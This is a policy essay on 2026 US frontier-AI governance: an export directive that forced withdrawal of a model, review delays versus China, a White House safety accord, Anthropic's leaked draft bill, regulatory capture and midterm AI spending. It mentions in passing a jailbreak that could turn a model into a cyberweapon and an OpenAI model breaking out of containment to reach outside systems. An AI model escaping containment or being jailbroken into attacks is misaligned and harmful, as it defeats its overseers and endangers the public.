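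The lack of reasons also makes it hard to rule out retaliation. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the directive as a vindication of the Pentagon's earlier decision to stop working with Anthropic. His reaction somewhat supports the suspicion that the government was punishing a company it disliked, although the government's request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that it was worried about powerful models in general. If the government had issued a written finding about the danger, a court could have compared it with the evidence.

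Events partly confirmed Sacks's fear that voluntary review would turn into a licence. By July a cabinet secretary was talking about approving a model. But the power to stop Anthropic came from a 2018 export law, and Commerce could have sent the same letter even if Trump had never signed the June order. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May, while the order was on hold, that cancelling it would leave government access to models dependent on private deals without stable rules. They also predicted that an AI-enabled attack would then lead to a rushed and excessive response. No such attack had occurred by 12 June, but the shutdown was otherwise close to what they described.

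The best defence of the directive is that the government may have only hours to act. If a jailbreak does turn a public model into a cyberweapon, attackers can use it while officials write regulations or wait for a hearing. Publishing the reasons could teach more people the technique. These are good arguments for letting the government suspend a model first and justify the decision afterwards, but they don't explain why Anthropic itself received only verbal evidence. The government could have given the company a full account in confidence, and a judge could have examined it in private.

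An export control was also poorly suited to the danger. It would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while cutting off a hospital in Canada. The directive cut off both only because Anthropic could not tell them apart. An order to block the technique that Amazon had reported would have left most uses of the model unaffected.

A law that gave officials a narrow emergency power, with a time limit and a prompt hearing, would answer most of Londoño's complaints without requiring permission for every release. The FRONTIER Act proposes something like this and would stop officials from using other powers for the same purpose. Without that restriction, officials in a hurry could still avoid the fair procedure by sending a letter under the export power.

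Anthropic also wants a procedure in law. In its statement of 12 June, it wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It objected to how officials had used their power, whereas Londoño doubts that they should have that power.

### What a 30-day review would cost in the race with China

Trump publicly objected that the May draft might make America lose its lead over China. The objection has some merit, because a developer that joins a review releases its models later than one that doesn't, and Chinese developers would not join. How much a delay matters depends on how far behind Chinese developers are. The table shows how much of a lead each delay would use up, if the lead is the time between public releases of comparable models.

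| Delay | Share of a 3-month lead | Share of a 6-month lead | Share of a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 days (GPT-5.6) | 14% | 7% | 4% |
| 30 days (June order) | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| 90 days (May draft) | 99% | 49% | 25% |

The lengths given for the lead are assumptions. Evidence from June shows that Kimi K2.7, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched Fable 5 on the tasks in Amazon's report, so withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep the ability to do those tasks from attackers. The match does not show that Moonshot had caught up, because Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, could also write the exploit code, and an exercise that weak and strong models both pass cannot measure the gap between them.

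Improvements in algorithms give another measure of how much a delay helps a rival. At the 3-fold and 6-fold yearly rates discussed earlier, the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by about 9% or 14% in 30 days, and by about 24% or 36% in 90 days. A month's delay therefore gives a rival a modest advantage and three months a considerable one, so Trump had a better case against the May draft than against the order he signed.

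If a review delayed the public release of every American model by 30 days, the American lead in public releases would shrink by 30 days in total, not by 30 days for each model, because developers can train the next model while officials examine the last. They can also keep using the new model internally. The delay would postpone revenue and customer feedback, which could slow later work somewhat. But officials could do some of their testing while the developer was doing its own, which would make the added delay shorter than 30 days.

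Queues could make the delay much longer. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent three-month period in which developers released six models, and doubt whether CAISI has the resources to review so many. Suppose one model arrives every 15 days and a single team needs 30 days to review each. The sixth model's review would finish 105 days after the model arrived, but a second team would cut that to 30 days. The June order avoids the queue by limiting the government's access to 30 days, but short-staffed officials would then have to let some models through with little testing. The request to OpenAI had no published deadline.

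It is also uncertain how much China would gain from a delay, since distillation requires access to the American model. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, copy abilities from its models in this way. If Anthropic is right, delaying a model's public release by a month also delays those laboratories' access to it by a month, which would offset part of the supposed loss.

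The size of the lead also affects what a review can achieve. If American models are well ahead, defenders can use the extra month to repair weaknesses before criminals get a comparable tool, and the delay uses up little of the lead. If Chinese developers are about to publish an equally capable open-weight model, the review uses up much of the lead and any protection is brief. People who fear that China is close behind therefore have good reason to want short reviews, while those who think the lead is large should find a month acceptable.

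The export directive probably endangered America's lead in AI more than a predictable month of testing would. Rozenshtein notes that a long ban could have shaken confidence in American AI companies, and that barring foreign staff from the models could drive away researchers the companies depend on. A foreign customer who has seen an American model withdrawn overnight also has a reason to keep a Chinese open-weight model in reserve, since nobody can withdraw it.

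### The White House accord of 29 September

After the Hugging Face breach, the administration turned to promises from the companies. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. That day he had also told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists the accord's four layers of oversight. A company must monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and give the audit reports to an independent committee of its board.

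The accord covers training, so it addresses accidents like the one at OpenAI in July, which a review shortly before release would have missed. It also leaves every release decision to the company, which should please critics of licensing. But it has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

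If a company told the public that it followed the accord and did not, the Federal Trade Commission could still argue that it had deceived people, much as California accuses OpenAI of doing. The commission was already investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, prefers to enforce existing law and has warned that companies may use safety as a reason to lobby for rules that act as a "moat" against competitors.

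On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, with a report on AI's risks and opportunities due in 120 days, around the start of February 2027 (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026)). Members of the force met the accord's signatories on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They have until 31 January to put in place minimum standards for their internal controls, and will "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by then.

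The auditors may therefore start work before the companies have settled the standards for the audits. Because the companies will write those standards themselves, an auditor could find that a developer had kept all its promises without learning whether those promises were strict enough.

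## Anthropic's draft bill and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic, one of the companies that signed the White House accord, has also written its own bill. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft that the company had been showing to members of Congress. Anthropic had built its reputation on asking for strict rules, and critics took the draft as a sign that it now wanted weak ones.

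### What the draft would do

Under the draft bill, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a catastrophe that would kill or badly hurt more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to issue the order. No other federal body could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

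Anthropic's draft bill would require developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the department, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Independent evaluators would examine each developer periodically and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

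The draft puts into legal language much of Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which the company published in June. The framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Most critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act.

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
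|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | A federal court, at Commerce's request | The Secretary of Commerce, with a hearing afterwards |
| Outside evaluators | Register with Commerce and certify themselves | Need a licence to assess the largest developers |
| Power to set safety standards | None for Commerce | An under secretary writes minimum requirements |
| State laws overridden | Disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, plus state orders suspending a model | New duties on disclosure, audits and incident reporting |

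### The critics and Anthropic's defence

Mother Jones (2026) objected that under Anthropic's draft the government could do nothing about a model likely to kill only a few people, or about fraud committed with AI. The government could not block a model on either ground, but criminal and injury law would still apply. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft's thresholds came from California law. The FRONTIER Act uses almost the same thresholds, so they do not make Anthropic's draft the weaker bill. But California's SB 53 uses them mainly to determine which risks a developer must plan for and report, while the draft would also use them to determine when a court may intervene.

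The Hugging Face breach was far below these thresholds. Cimino says the draft would require a report whenever a model breaks out of containment and gains access to outside systems. If so, OpenAI would have had to report the breach, but the breach would not have been grounds for using the draft's blocking power.

The procedure for blocking a model is a more serious weakness. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, now at the advocacy group Encode, noticed that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. He concluded that the bill would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop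 than it is under existing law.

Cimino answered that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse, though he agreed that the standard must not be impossible to meet. He also said the draft leaves export controls in place. If he is right, the Commerce Department could still send a letter like the one that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 in June. The draft would then strictly limit the open procedure for stopping a model but let the government keep using a secretive one.

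The June directive probably explains much of this part of the draft. Charlie Bullock, who had praised the FRONTIER Act, observed that someone who takes safety seriously might still limit emergency powers if they did not trust the president to use them responsibly. He called Anthropic's bill "pretty reasonable" and said it offered more than other frontier developers had, but he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher, writing in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthropic seemed to fear enforcement against itself more than it feared a government unable to enforce rules against anyone.

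Critics also doubted that the evaluators would be independent. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* described letting AI companies pay them as a conflict of interest. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would also pay their assessors, but the assessors would need a licence that the government could withhold. Bullock expects unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Anthropic's framework warned of such "evaluator shopping" in June and suggested ways to prevent it, but the draft bill left those measures out. Cimino said the company was still considering its options.

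Anthropic seemed to have changed its mind on state law. In May 2025 it was lobbying members of Congress to vote against the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, according to *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025). Its June 2026 framework accepted preemption only if Congress passed a federal law at least as strong as the measures the framework proposed. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, argued that the draft did not meet this condition and was in places weaker than existing state law. For example, the framework had suggested that an agency might bar a developer from releasing further models if the developer had not completed a proper independent evaluation, but the draft's power to block a model applies only to an imminent catastrophe.

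The clause against state orders could also affect lawsuits. Eight states were already asking a court to stop OpenAI from testing advanced models until it had adequate safeguards, Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the draft preserves state common law on liability, but a state that can only sue for damages after a dangerous test cannot prevent the test. Within days of the leak, Anthropic conceded that its preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

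Hashim's objection to the draft's rigidity may matter most in the long run. The Commerce Department could not set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so if the rules proved too weak, only Congress could strengthen them. Dickinson's complaint about writing mistaken guesses into law would apply to this draft even though its duties are light, because the draft would also stop the states from correcting the mistakes.

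Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, containment failures and the use of AI to automate AI research. Bullock adds that the draft would give evaluators better access to information. These provisions would all create work for Anthropic, so the draft is more than an attempt to escape regulation.

### Testing whether companies want to exclude rivals

"Regulatory capture" can mean that a company wants rules its rivals cannot meet, or that it wants to weaken the rules that bind it. These motives should lead to different behaviour. A company trying to exclude rivals should favour duties that it can meet more easily than they can, and should object when a bill exempts small developers. A company that only wants to avoid costs should oppose any rule that binds it, and should welcome an exemption only if it qualifies.

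OpenAI's call for licences in 2023 fits the first motive fairly well, because OpenAI was already established and could probably have met the conditions more easily than a later entrant. But Altman proposed licensing models above some future level of capability, so the proposal would have placed no burden on OpenAI until Congress passed a law and an agency set that level.

OpenAI was less enthusiastic about the EU AI Act, which was close to adoption. In June 2023 Time reported, from documents obtained from the European Commission, that OpenAI had lobbied to soften the law. OpenAI had argued in 2022 that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk, although people could use it for high-risk purposes. This is the usual argument for regulating use, and OpenAI may have believed it. Accepting it would also have moved most of the compliance work to OpenAI's customers. In 2024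 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which would have bound it and exempted nearly every start-up.

Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047, then gave the amended bill cautious support and stated its doubts in its letter to Newsom. THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) attributes that support to revisions the company had helped to influence. Some of these revisions, such as removing most penalties for careless conduct that had not yet caused harm, made the bill less burdensome for Anthropic. They did the same for every other covered developer, so they gave Anthropic no obvious advantage.

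In September 2025 Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse SB 53, according to KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. Anthropic wrote in its endorsement that "prescriptive technical mandates" had plagued the previous year's efforts, and it preferred SB 53's disclosure duties.

| Proposal | Company's position | Effect on the company | Effect on smaller developers |
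|---|---|---|---|
| Licences, 2023 | OpenAI asked for them | Needs a licence above a future capability level | The same, if they reach that level |
| EU duties on general-purpose models, 2022–23 | OpenAI sought to narrow them | Covered | Covered |
| SB 1047, 2024 | OpenAI opposed it; Anthropic cautiously supported the amended bill | Covered above the thresholds | Nearly all exempt |
| SB 53, 2025 | Anthropic endorsed it | Covered | Exempt from the heavier duties |

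Of the four proposals, only the call for licences looks much like an attempt to exclude rivals. A company with that aim would have had little reason to support SB 53, whose heavier duties start at $500 million in annual revenue. But four proposals are a small sample, and lobbyists may ask for something different in private.

In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic on X of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups. Amodei replied that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers. That is a good answer, because Anthropic would lose revenue if a law ruined the start-ups that build products on Claude. Sacks was also not a neutral observer, as White House officials had regarded Anthropic as an obstacle since at least May, when Albergotti reported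 their irritation.

A more plausible version of Sacks's charge is that regulation would burden Anthropic's large competitors more than Anthropic, which had published a safety framework for years before any law required one. Suppose complying with a rule costs $2 million a year, and Anthropic already spends $1.8 million of that. The rule would add $200,000 to Anthropic's annual costs and $2 million to those of a rival that did none of the required work. But the $1.8 million difference is only 0.018% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, far too little to affect competition between companies of that size. A duty that delayed releases or forbade a rival's way of doing business could affect competition much more.

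Anthropic's June framework has one provision of that kind, which would create channels for developers to report distillation of their models to the government and to one another. This could help stop hostile states from copying dangerous abilities, but it would also help leading developers obstruct one of the cheapest ways for a rival to catch up. Reporting alone would not stop anybody from distilling a model, but a later law might punish the distillation that the reports revealed. Critics of capture should watch that possibility more closely than the disclosure duties in SB 53.

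When Anthropic published the framework, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted renewed accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. Four months later, critics complained that the draft's rules were too weak. The draft would apply the same rules to all the largest developers and exempt smaller ones, so it does not set strict rules for others and weak ones for Anthropic, which is one way both criticisms could be right.

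OpenAI has also moved towards regulation. It had published a blueprint for a federal framework by June 2026, and Reuters reported on 9 September, after the Hugging Face breach, that it was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's critique of the blueprint, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), found that its most important requirements, including tests for severe risks and outside audits, depended on methods that do not yet exist. A company risks little at first by supporting such requirements. But OpenAI also asked California to require monitoring during tests, which developers can do now, making its change of position more credible. Public anger and lawsuits had by then made some regulation likely, so OpenAI may also have wanted a part in writing it.

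### Election spending in 2026

Companies and their executives can also influence regulation by funding election campaigns. In August 2025, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a new network that favors light federal regulation. It is built around super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. A rival network that supports stricter rules, Public First, started a few months later.

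Election records show that Amodei gave $1 million to Public First (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that the money not be spent on elections. The condition has limited effect, because the gift can free up the nonprofit's other money for elections.

These totals are from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated report published after the November elections. Public First reported its own total.

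| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

The win counts are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future gave money to many candidates in safe seats. Some winners may not share its views. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who was among its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails, and Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, endorsed state AI laws after the group spent over $2 million on advertisements for him.

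By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $50.7 million on all primaries, including $21.3 million (42%) to support or oppose Bores in New York's 12th district. The syndicated report's figures for that race total $23 million, and the sources do not explain the difference. Bores lost in June. His RAISE Act puts its heavier duties only on large developers, so protecting start-ups from compliance costs can hardly explain an $8 million campaign against him. Leading the Future more likely wanted to warn other legislators against writing such laws.

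If so, the warning had mixed results. The campaign against Bores mobilised people who wanted stricter rules, and after OpenAI employees protested, Brockman withdrew from a planned second donation of $25 million. Meta recovered $25 million of the $65 million it had put into politics, according to a report that Mowshowitz quotes. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that by 26 October Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested races in the general election.

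UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that Public First spent $3 million on a committee supporting Scott Wiener. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in Congress. A sceptic could say that Anthropic's allies were rewarding a legislator whose bills Anthropic had helped to shape. But those bills also applied to Anthropic, and Bores attacked Anthropic's draft in October even though Public First had supported him.

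These totals leave out some of the money. Leading the Future includes a nonprofit that can run political issue ads without naming its donors (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*). It also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog group has complained that this broke federal disclosure rules. Donors also gave directly to parties and candidates for reasons unrelated to AI, so it is impossible to say how much the industry spent to influence AI policy.

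### Capture that keeps regulation weak

Stigler's theory is mostly about industries that obtain regulation for their own benefit, but researchers who study AI policy worry more about industries that prevent it. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about what capture would look like and how companies might achieve it. The experts were mainly concerned that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that put too much weight on some goals.

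Fifteen of the 17 interviewees said companies exert influence through agenda-setting, which means getting officials to discuss some problems rather than others. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control over the information officials receive. Seven mentioned the companies' prestige, and seven mentioned their influence on the media.

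These numbers show how many experts mentioned a channel, not how often it changes a law. Seventeen people are too few to represent everyone who works on AI policy, and they described a period before most of the laws and campaigns discussed here. They might also take a weak law as evidence of capture when legislators had simply disagreed with them. The study is mainly useful for identifying which channels to investigate.

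Some evidence since then supports the experts' concern. OpenAI tried to narrow the EU's rules and opposed SB 1047, and technology companies sought to preempt state laws before Congress had agreed on any federal duties. Even Dean Ball, a sceptic of government regulation, expects little lobbying for protection from competitors. His paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which proposed private overseers, claims that technology companies have very rarely lobbied for such protection in recent decades. Large companies have more often used existing rules to their advantage.

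American procedure also favours those who want to stop a law. A bill has to pass both chambers and avoid a veto, and a spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. A company that wants a rule to burden its rivals has to win at every stage, and companies that want no rule can stop it by winning at any one of them. If a bill faced four stages and had an independent 50% chance at each, it would pass one time in 16. Real stages are not independent, but the calculation shows why blocking a bill is usually easier than passing one.

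But companies do not always succeed in blocking laws. California, New York and Illinois have all regulated frontier developers. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 after the Computer and Communications Industry Association asked him to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast. Capture is easiest when voters are not paying attention, but in late 2026 they were paying attention to AI. By election day two-thirds of them thought it would do society more harm than good, so legislators had reason to fear the public more than the industry's money.

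Preventing a rule is not always capture either. If Newsom was right about SB 1047, the companies that opposed it served the public as well as themselves. One way to judge a company's sincerity is to compare its lobbying with what it says about the danger. An investor who doubts that AI could cause a catastrophe can honestly oppose rules meant to prevent one. Anthropic warns of catastrophe, so its support for only a weak power to prevent it needs a different explanation. Its experience in June provides that explanation, since a company can believe both that AI is dangerous and that the present government might abuse its powers.

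Ball's paper adds that groups other than AI companies might capture a regulator. AI threatens the income of teachers, lawyers, doctors, banks and media companies, and each group could ask for rules that protect its jobs in the name of safety. Private interests might therefore shape a strict rule as much as a weak one. This is a reason to keep a frontier regulator's duties narrow, because a bar association, for example, would have little to gain from lobbying over a law about biological weapons.

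### Remedies and the evidence for them

The first remedy is to publish what companies ask the government for. American lobbyists already have to report every quarter how much they spend and which subjects they lobby on, but not which officials they met or what texts they supplied. These reports can show that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, as Mother Jones noted, but the company's draft bill became public only because somebody leaked it.

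The leak is some evidence that publicity works, since Anthropic promised within days to revise the preemption clause. In the European case, Time obtained OpenAI's proposals about nine months after the company made them, which was late for anyone who wanted to answer them. A legislature could require members to publish any bill text that a company gives them, perhaps within two weeks. The rule would also have to cover meetings, because companies might otherwise explain what they want in conversation. Companies could still influence legislators, but their rivals and critics could reply in time.

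Exempting small developers spares them the fixed costs of compliance. Ball also wrote a draft statute that applies its transparency duties only to the largest AI developers, to avoid burdening small businesses and start-ups. Anthropic's framework also exempts smaller developers, but it covers any company that meets either its revenue test or its spending test. It would therefore cover a laboratory with a large research budget and no sales, which the heavier duties in existing state laws do not.

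Nobody has yet measured whether such exemptions preserve competition in frontier AI, because the laws are too new. The exemptions spare small developers the direct cost, but customers may still prefer large suppliers, as websites apparently did after the GDPR. Exemptions also don't prevent weaker rules for large companies, which are the main complaint about Anthropic's draft. Large developers may support an exemption because it divides the industry's critics and removes a popular argument against a mild bill.

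There is better evidence for funding evaluators independently, though it comes from another industry. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative in a two-year experiment, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other staff repeat some measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy.

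Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then reduced their pollution. The experiment shows that paying auditors differently can change both what they report and how companies behave, but it changed several things at once, so it does not show how much each contributed.

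Anthropic's June framework suggests much the same for AI: a common industry fund, random assignment of highly rated evaluators in important cases, and a waiting period before evaluators may take jobs with developers. The October draft's requirement that payment not depend on the result is far weaker. A Gujarati auditor on a fixed fee could still lose next year's contract for reporting bad news, and so could an AI evaluator whom the developer chooses.

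Random assignment would be easy to write into either bill, and even a government with little technical knowledge could run it. Repeating the measurements would be harder. Two inspectors can check each other's measurements of a chimney, but two evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a model could help somebody build a weapon, and no instrument can settle the question. A regulator could at least have a second evaluator repeat the first one's tests and publish any differences. That would expose careless or dishonest testing, though it could not show whether the tests covered the right dangers.
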